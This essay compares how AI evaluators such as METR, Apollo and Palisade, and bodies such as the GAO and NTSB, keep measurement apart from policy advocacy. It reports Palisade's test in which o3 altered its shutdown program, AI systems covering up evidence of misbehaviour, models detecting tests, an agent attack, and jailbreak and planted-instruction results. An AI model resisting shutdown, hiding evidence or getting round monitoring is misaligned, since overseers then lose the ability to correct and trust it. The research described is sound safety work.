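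In two posts from 2025, METR made recommendations that no government had asked for. In January, it argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models just before release isn't enough, because they can also be dangerous while a company is using them internally. It called on companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and publish policies on how they decide to build more powerful models, and it called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. These are condition proposals. METR also made a consequence proposal in the post, urging companies to develop better ways to monitor and control their AI systems.

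In June, METR published a condition proposal, "What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?", which it describes as its current views on the information that would make those risks visible.

### A public hearing and a private briefing

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He began by describing the job as a science arbiter would, stressing that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

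Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter also told the senators AI agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. He said people often couldn't supervise the agents in detail because they did so much so quickly, and companies used other AI systems to watch them. He urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier systems can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents behave in ways nobody wanted.

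The facts about agents belong to the first degree of policy work, and the request for disclosure belongs to the third. Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, went further and argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Krishnan does not report Painter taking a position on liability. Several senators supported Painter's call for more reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Senators can want more disclosure whether or not they support liability, so Painter's request was useful to people who disagreed about Hawley's proposal.

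METR had less control over the setting of Bernie Sanders's briefing for senators two weeks earlier, where Ajeya Cotra was due to speak alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. Sanders was not neutral. He wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He and Representative Greg Casar had recently introduced a bill to ban AI systems that surpass human thinking and to pause advanced development until federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*. The Next Web, citing Axios, listed a pause among the topics for discussion.

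The briefing did take place. Cirrone (2026) mentions it in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, an article based on an interview with Tegmark, who wants a regulator for AI like the one for food and drugs. But the meeting was private, and what Cotra told the senators, if she spoke as planned, hasn't been made public. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether she followed METR's rule of explaining without persuading.

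Cotra had a good reason to be there. She had spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack with a METR colleague and Redwood's chief scientist, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Without her, the senators might have heard only from two people best known for their warnings, and from no one who had examined the evidence first-hand. But she also had strong views. Common Dreams recalled her 2022 analysis, in which she argued that unchecked AI development would probably lead to a "full-blown AI takeover".

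Two news outlets also left out her connection with METR. The Next Web called her an independent researcher, and Common Dreams called her an AI safety researcher. The omission may have spared METR some association with Sanders's bill, but readers didn't learn that her employer had a reputation for neutrality to protect.

METR published Painter's written testimony in full, so readers can see which parts are evidence and which are advice. It could do much the same for a private briefing by publishing the speaker's notes, except for anything confidential, and stating whether the speaker represents METR. METR can't choose the other guests or the organizer's bill, but readers would know what its employee had planned to say.

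### What METR has published since 2023

METR's updates page offers a rough way to check whether these examples are typical. It has 35 entries, from 11 June 2023 to 5 November 2026. For the count below, each entry belongs to one class, which depends on its title and METR's one-sentence description of it. The rule has five steps, and an entry goes into the first class that fits:

1. An official reply is an answer to a government consultation or testimony to a legislature, whatever METR recommends in it.
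2. A test or review reports on an evaluation, an attempt to break a company's monitoring, or a developer's methods or evidence.
3. An unsolicited proposal argues for something companies or governments should do. It is a condition proposal if it mainly concerns information, access or standards, and a consequence proposal if it mainly concerns safeguards or stopping.
4. A description sets out companies' existing safety policies.
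5. Everything else concerns METR's own affairs, such as staff, funding, security and working methods.

| Class | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 5 November) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official replies | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tests and reviews | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Condition proposals | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Consequence proposals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Descriptions of company policies | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
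| METR's own affairs | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| All entries | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 35 |

METR's policy output is fairly steady. It published two official replies or unsolicited proposals in 2023, three in 2024, four in 2025 and three in 2026. Their share of the items on the page fell from 44% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 because METR published many more reviews and tests.

The zeros for tests in 2023 and 2024 are misleading, because METR lists much of its research elsewhere on its site. In its letter to the White House, METR mentioned evaluating GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, yet the first test or review on the updates page dates from October 2025. The page is therefore a poor guide to how METR divides its time. It is a better guide to the kinds of proposals METR has made, but it is missing at least one. In November 2026, METR featured a proposal on its home page for better informing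 the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Judging by its title, it would be another condition proposal.

Several entries could reasonably go into another class. The most important is a post from October 2026. In its summary, METR says that companies should treat observability tools, which record what an AI system does, as "security-critical infrastructure" because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehavior. The post counts as a consequence proposal because METR asks for a safeguard in response to something it has observed. But the safeguard would also preserve the evidence that investigators need, which makes the post close to a condition proposal. If it moved to that class, the RSP page of 2023 would be the only consequence proposal in the table.

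The January 2025 post on the danger of unreleased models could be reclassified in the opposite direction, as a consequence proposal. It counts as a condition proposal here because METR's summary is about the limits of testing before release, but METR also asks for better monitoring and control in the post. If the post were classified by those requests, METR would have made one consequence proposal in each of 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the table would show no move away from them.

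Other doubtful cases affect the amount of policy work more than its direction. A March 2025 post explains why people should be able to read an AI system's reasoning and trust that it reflects how the system reached its answer. It counts as a condition proposal because evaluators need that information, but someone could call it a technical argument. METR's list of company safety policies and its December 2025 update on what those policies have in common count as descriptions, though a critic might say that METR was promoting its own idea by describing how widely companies had adopted it. Counting both as policy work would raise the 2025 total from four entries to six.

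Sorting the official replies by content would also matter. The White House letter contains both kinds of proposal, so METR was still making consequence proposals in 2025, even if the 2023 page is the only entry in its row.

### Whether METR has changed course

METR has changed its emphasis, though less than the table might suggest. In 2023, it mainly proposed what companies should do when a test showed danger, up to pausing. In most of its later unsolicited proposals, it asks for information or access, as Painter did at the Senate hearing. But METR already called for firm commitments on access in its early years, and it continued to recommend safeguards in 2025 and 2026. It also still tells companies what it thinks their safety policies should include.

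METR hasn't explained the change or clearly acknowledged one. Barnes thought its broad strategy had always been about the same, but she added that her memory wasn't very good and that she wouldn't be surprised if she had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments, such as promises to pause. METR says on its *Careers* page that it "helped propose" frontier safety policies and has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1. That wording is consistent with METR seeing its work on the original idea as finished.

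METR may have stopped promoting RSPs simply because most major developers now have similar policies, in which case it could still believe that every developer should commit to pausing under certain conditions. It may also have lost some confidence in promises that companies can withdraw, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It might then think that outsiders should focus on getting information and leave it to governments to impose the conditions. A developer deciding whether to keep its own pledge would want to know which of these METR believes, and METR could explain its reasons plainly without campaigning for anything.

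## How other organizations draw the line

METR has no rule against recommending policies and decides case by case how far to go. Other organizations that measure AI draw clearer lines. Apollo Research ties its proposals to its own findings, and government institutes leave policy to ministers. The Center for AI Safety has a sister organization that lobbies. Epoch AI mostly stays out of policy, while the Future of Life Institute measures and campaigns under the same name.

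### Proposals that follow from the research

Apollo Research promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to focus on "justifiable, grounded policy proposals derived from our work". Most of that work concerns scheming. Under this rule, Apollo can advise a government on how to detect deceptive models but would have little to say about copyright.

Apollo largely followed the rule in 2025. After the US government asked its defence and intelligence agencies to develop standards for checking AI systems, Apollo Research (2025) published a memorandum on what those agencies should test before acquiring a frontier system, and when and how to test it. Apollo based the advice on its experience testing models for scheming.

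In May 2026, Apollo Research also drew on its own field to argue for deeper access, citing models' ability to notice when they are being tested. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test (Apollo Research, 2026). Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to detect the problem, but evaluators can do so only if the developer lets them. Apollo also expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

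Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* is less closely tied to research. It lists five positions from Apollo's years as a nonprofit. Apollo argues that evaluations alone can't assure safety, that developers should test systems throughout their life, and that governments should connect test results to records of later incidents. It also wants a more professional evaluation industry, with a code of conduct and eventually certification. The last position, on international action, mentions cross-border licensing, treaties and "red lines".

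Tests for scheming can support the first of these claims, since a model that deceives its testers could pass their tests. They can't show that a treaty would work better than national laws, because that depends on diplomacy, enforcement and cost. Apollo stops short of demanding a treaty and presents it as something better monitoring could inform. But the example shows how the rule can fail, because someone who has found that a model deceives people can trace almost any proposal for controlling AI back to that finding.

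METR refuses payment from AI companies, whereas Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should earn a living as people in established industries do. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in one of these organizations has to stay out of its evaluation.

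These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but they don't remove the assessor's incentive to keep a customer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money. An assessor would then depend less on any one company, but somebody would still have to decide who got the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore treats collecting money and distributing it as separate problems.

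In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Philanthropic donors still fund its policy work and some of its research.

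Apollo's product team creates a possible conflict of interest that the published rules, which predate the team by two months, don't address. Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. If Apollo also tests a customer's models, it would resemble an accounting firm that sells software to a company and then audits it. Apollo might also gain customers when it warns that agents are hard to monitor.

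Apollo has reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of very fast and dangerous AI progress. He may well resist investors who want to weaken the research for profit, but his appointment will not reassure sceptics who think Apollo exaggerates the danger.

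Apollo Research's proposals in autumn 2026 showed the same mixture of good reasons and self-interest. On 29 September it argued that meaningful testing requires outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had arisen early in development, so testing only the finished model could not have caught it. The next day Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and proposed four steps.

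Apollo soon got work of this kind. The news list beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) includes an announcement from 16 November 2026 of a pilot at OpenAI, in which six evaluators would spend four months looking at training, testing and internal use. Apollo promised public reports, including on the limits of its access. The argument for embedded evaluators doesn't depend on which organization won the work, but Apollo's staff will now spend months beside the people they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so they become less familiar with the developer's staff, and warns that too much developer control over evaluators' notes could make the assessment less independent or less credible.

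### Governments that test and decide

When the British government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. In May 2024 AISI published test results for several companies' models and found that all of them were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It identified the models only by colour names, so readers could not tell which company had made which. The anonymity kept attention on the technology and let AISI avoid a dispute with any one developer, but it also meant that nobody could use the results to choose a safer product.

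AISI says the benefits of independent testing include encouraging companies to improve their safety and helping governments identify useful interventions. It eventually wants to define in advance which results would put a model above each capability threshold. AISI would then influence when ministers had to respond, though ministers would still choose the response.

Ministers can influence AISI in return. In February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government described a new agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. There is no sign that either decision changed a test result. But the government that runs AISI and sets its priorities also wants to do business with companies AISI tests.

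In the United States, a member of the cabinet himself interpreted the results of a government evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

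CAISI made no policy recommendation, but the announcement of its results quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's comparison couldn't support this, because it tested models from one Chinese developer, and foreign AI also includes models from French and Canadian companies. A reader could accept every figure and conclude only that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor.

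The administration had also influenced the choice of tests. In its AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, it told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models. The finding may be accurate and useful, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask for a similar test of how often models repeat misleading claims by the American government.

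CAISI's staff could therefore measure carefully, recommend nothing, and still have their work presented as part of a campaign for American products. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing its findings on its own page a few days before any minister comments on them. Leicht suggests that government institutes should decide what to test, which would also be safer if a minister could not choose the subjects alone.

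### Separate organizations for research and advocacy

The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund divide the work between two legal entities. The Center is a charity under American tax law, which limits how much it can lobby and forbids it from supporting candidates. The Action Fund is a type of nonprofit that can lobby without that limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. Many American causes have a similar pair of organizations. The law separates their money and activities, but the public may still not see them as independent of each other.

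The dispute over SB 1047 tested this arrangement, because the Action Fund co-sponsored the bill but opponents attacked the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Few people following the dispute would have cared which of the two bodies was the co-sponsor. The Center had already taken a public position itself in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

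Even so, the dispute does not seem to have damaged the Center's measurements much. In January 2025, it and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. OpenAI had opposed the Center's bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but in February 2025 it publicized how well its new research tool had done on the exam.

This is better evidence of trust than a compliment from an ally, but it is still limited. OpenAI could run the exam itself, so it didn't have to trust the Center's judgement about the result, and it had a high score to advertise. An organization that mainly produces confidential reviews of companies' safeguards can't count on the same treatment, because outsiders have to rely much more on its word.

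The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) separates advocacy from measurement differently. It promotes audits of frontier AI companies, and when it launched publicly in January 2026, it described itself as a research and policy institute that would help others do them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI has promoted four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

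Because AVERI doesn't sell audits, it gains no fees if governments require them. It also has no results of its own that readers might suspect it of adjusting to suit its policy. But people who don't do audits can design a standard that is too expensive or that companies can satisfy on paper, so AVERI needs evaluators to tell it what is practical. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists Sean McGregor, one of AVERI's founders, as a speaker for the launch of a joint forum with METR, RAND and others. Evaluators who advise AVERI may gain work from its proposals, so Leicht's worry about one group lobbying for another's income still applies.

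### Staying out of the argument

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, collects data on AI models, computing power and spending. It also runs benchmarks and forecasts how AI will develop. The institute generally leaves readers to decide what governments and companies should do about its findings. People on all sides of the AI debate use its charts.

Epoch publishes many of its staff's opinions in a newsletter called *Gradient Updates*, with a notice that the posts represent their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. Under this policy, researchers can disagree with one another in public. But readers have to distinguish an Epoch dataset from an Epoch employee's essay about it, and both appear on the same website.

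Epoch's largest controversy was about its ties to OpenAI, not about policy. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems meant to test the best AI systems. The next month OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model, and Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had informally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was withholding some problems from OpenAI as a check. But some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

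An evaluator can stay out of policy arguments and still lose trust over money and access. Epoch had no position on regulation to attack, so critics focused on its tie to a developer, which was a better reason for doubt. Becoming more neutral about policy would not have addressed this doubt about Epoch's independence, but Epoch could negotiate the right to disclose a sponsor before starting work.

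Declining to take positions also doesn't let an organization control how people use its work. In April 2025 three people from Epoch started Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work. Some people in AI safety were angry that expertise from an institute they had supported would help speed up AI. Epoch had never promised that its staff or data would serve their cause, but it hadn't said otherwise, so they had been able to assume it. The critic who thinks METR's time-horizon chart mainly helps investors could make the same complaint about Epoch, which offers even less advice with its charts.

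### Measuring as a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Max Tegmark's organization, doesn't claim to be neutral. It published an open letter in 2023 and, in October 2025, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

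FLI's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). No company got more than a D for its plans to control systems that could threaten human survival. FLI publishes the evidence behind the grades, so readers can check, for example, whether a company really lacks a whistleblowing policy.

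The grades are harder to separate from FLI's aims than this evidence is. One of the graded subjects is "existential safety", which a panel of people who thought such risks remote would probably have left out. The first edition of the index, in 2024, also considered how companies had lobbied on safety regulation, so a company that opposed a bill for good reasons could do worse on a measure of safety. FLI's index is most useful to a reader who looks at the individual indicators and ignores the overall grade.

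Palisade Research, a nonprofit in California, builds demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour to inform policymakers and the public. In 2025 it gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. The models could avoid the shutdown by altering the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 altered the program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow itself to be shut down, it still altered the program in 7 of 100.

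Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models might simply have been confused, since they had also been told to finish the problems. They repeated the test, clearly telling the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade responded with further tests and found that clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance, but some models still resisted. This result was more precise and less dramatic than the first headlines about a model refusing to die.

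Palisade's aim makes it likely to look for scenarios in which a model does something alarming. This is an acceptable way to find out whether such behaviour can happen at all, because one good example is enough, but a poor way to find out how often it happens in ordinary use. A senator who watches a demonstration probably wants to know how common the behaviour is, and may think the demonstration has shown that. Because Palisade was open about its setup, critics with a different view could rerun the experiment, and their objection led to better tests.

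Both organizations are openly issue advocates in Pielke's sense, rather than neutral arbiters. They can say what they think a finding means, which METR often avoids doing. But this limits their access, so they mostly have to work with public models and documents.

### Three American bodies with longer histories

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, estimates the cost of proposed laws and some of their other effects, but makes no policy recommendations. In March 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. It did not say whether the savings justified the increase in uninsured people. The Trump administration still attacked the estimate, even though Republican leaders had chosen the CBO's director.

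The CBO also publishes long lists of ways to reduce the deficit, with arguments for and against each, and recommends none of them. This is close to Pielke's honest broker. An AI evaluator could do something similar for several proposed thresholds, for example by estimating how many existing models each would have caught and how long each would have delayed them.

People who ask for neutral estimates can manipulate them. Members of Congress know the CBO usually reports costs over ten years, so they can write a bill whose largest costs come later, or give a tax cut an expiry date that they expect a later Congress to remove. The CBO can point this out, but it has to estimate the bill as written. An AI developer can exploit a measurement in much the same way by training a model to do well on a known test.

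The Government Accountability Office (GAO), founded in 1921, investigates how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. Unlike the CBO, it routinely makes recommendations. In December 2023 it reported that many agencies had incomplete or inaccurate lists of how they used AI, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Agencies typically carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years.

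A GAO finding normally has four parts: the standard an agency should meet, what the agency is actually doing, why there is a gap, and what harm the gap does. The auditors then recommend a way to remove the cause. In the AI case, an executive order had already required agencies to list their uses of AI, so when the GAO found that agencies weren't complying, it did not have to argue that the lists were a good idea.

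The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. Peter Wildeford had this kind of investigation in mind when he compared the Hugging Face attack to a crash. The NTSB's recommendations often go beyond existing rules, since an accident may show that a rule is missing. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB urged railways to install systems that could stop a train automatically. Congress did not require them until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

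That delay is the obvious drawback of having an investigator that can only recommend. But the NTSB kept its reputation through decades of calling for expensive equipment that railways did not want, so proposing policy doesn't always ruin an investigator's credibility.

### What protects the GAO and the NTSB

Both bodies have a mandate from Congress. The law requires the NTSB to investigate accidents and recommend changes, so it is clear why the agency gives advice about trains. METR and Apollo chose their own missions, so a critic can ask why they focus on a particular danger and propose a particular remedy.

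The law also protects the leaders of the GAO and the NTSB. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him or her. The NTSB has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. This protection has limits, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair in 2025. Private evaluators have no equivalent protection. AISI is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own.

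Published methods also protect these bodies. The GAO writes auditing standards that its own staff follow, and it lets agencies comment on draft reports before publication. The NTSB lets companies involved in an accident help gather facts, because they know their own machines, but excludes them from the analysis. It publishes a large file of evidence with its findings.

Neither body can enforce its recommendations, so someone else has to consider the cost and take responsibility for the decision. This also avoids a self-review threat. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules for aircraft, and an FAA investigator might be reluctant to conclude that one of its rules had caused a crash. For this reason, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975.

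AI evaluators share this last protection but lack most of the others:

| | GAO | NTSB | METR and Apollo | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty set by law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Access to evidence | Can demand agencies' records and sue for them | Can issue subpoenas | Depends mainly on developers' consent | Depends mainly on agreements with developers |
| Must anyone reply to its recommendations? | Agencies must tell Congress what they have done | The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days | No | No |
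| Published method | Auditing standards | Procedures and evidence files | Papers and reports | Papers, reports and free testing software |
| Power to enforce | None | None | None | None |

The most important difference is that the NTSB can criticize a company and still subpoena it, while an AI evaluator may lose access to evidence if its policy proposal annoys a developer. In June 2024, during the investigation of a panel that had blown off a Boeing aircraft in flight, a Boeing executive gave reporters information that the NTSB had not released. The NTSB punished Boeing by cutting off its access to information from the investigation, but kept its own power to demand documents from the company.

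Companies also have a reason to be candid with the NTSB, because lawyers can't use the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A developer that gives METR embarrassing transcripts has no such assurance. Evaluators need legal protection too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, said that auditors have little protection against retaliation and few common standards, and that the companies they audit face little accountability. Several speakers wanted legal "safe harbours" for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

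AI evaluators could copy the GAO's four-part method more easily, but they often lack an agreed standard to judge a company against. Frontier safety policies have partly filled this gap. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could compare the result with Anthropic's own threshold. METR's role was then closer to the GAO's than in 2023, when it was proposing what such policies should contain. But unlike an agency audited against an executive order, a company can rewrite its own safety policy to avoid a bad audit.

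### The evaluators' joint standard

AI evaluators have begun to agree on the conditions they should work under. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. METR contributed to it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard for evaluators. They need enough access to the system, which means at least being able to put their own open-ended queries to it, and preferably having access to the model's internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and over how they present the findings.

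SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI could help people cause biological harm, helped write the standard and describes its own practices under it. It discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. It asks companies to cover its costs for some work and takes no money for other work. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not results that make them look bad. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

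Neither of these accounts of AEF-1 mentions any limit on policy work. SecureBio's list of conflicts covers funding, outside control and other interests relevant to an assessment. Those interests might include a policy the evaluator had helped write, but SecureBio doesn't give that as an example. The omission makes sense because AEF-1 is a standard for individual evaluations, and an evaluator can have full control over a test even if it campaigned for a law the year before. But AEF-1 offers little help to readers who worry about an evaluator's motives. The forum could help them by asking evaluators to list, in each report, any policy proposals that the result might support.

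The standard also can't create the access it calls for. Adan and colleagues note that it assumes evaluators already have enough access, and they ask who controls the computers, money and models that evaluation depends on. They examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings and found that teams who designed an evaluation but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. They count resources as an evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw them at will. By that test, METR's free use of companies' models leaves it partly dependent on them, however carefully it separates its measurements from its policy views.

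### The organizations side by side

| Organization | Does it recommend policy? | How it separates measurement from policy | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, cautiously | Tries to explain without persuading, and takes no money from AI companies | Readers can't easily tell how far it will go |
| Apollo Research | Yes | Derives proposals from its own research | Almost any proposal can be traced to a worrying result, and some would bring it business |
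| AISI | Rarely | Tests models and leaves regulation to ministers and Parliament | Ministers can change what it studies |
| CAISI | Not in its DeepSeek evaluation | Measures within a government department | A politician can attach a broader claim to its results |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Yes, mainly through the Action Fund | Puts research and lobbying in separate legal bodies | The public treats them as one |
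| AVERI | Yes | Promotes audits and leaves others to do them | It may propose audits that don't work in practice |
| Epoch AI | Generally not | Publishes data and forecasts, and labels staff opinions as personal | Undisclosed ties can damage trust anyway |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, including a ban on superintelligence | Outside experts award the grades in its index | Its aims affect which subjects get a grade |
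| Palisade Research | Yes | Publishes its setups so that others can repeat them | Audiences may mistake a striking example for a typical one |
| CBO | No | Estimates the effects of policies that others propose | Legislators write bills to suit its method |
| GAO | Yes | Compares agencies with standards, usually ones set by others | Agencies can decline to act |
| NTSB | Yes | Investigates and recommends, while other bodies make the rules | Decades can pass before anyone acts |
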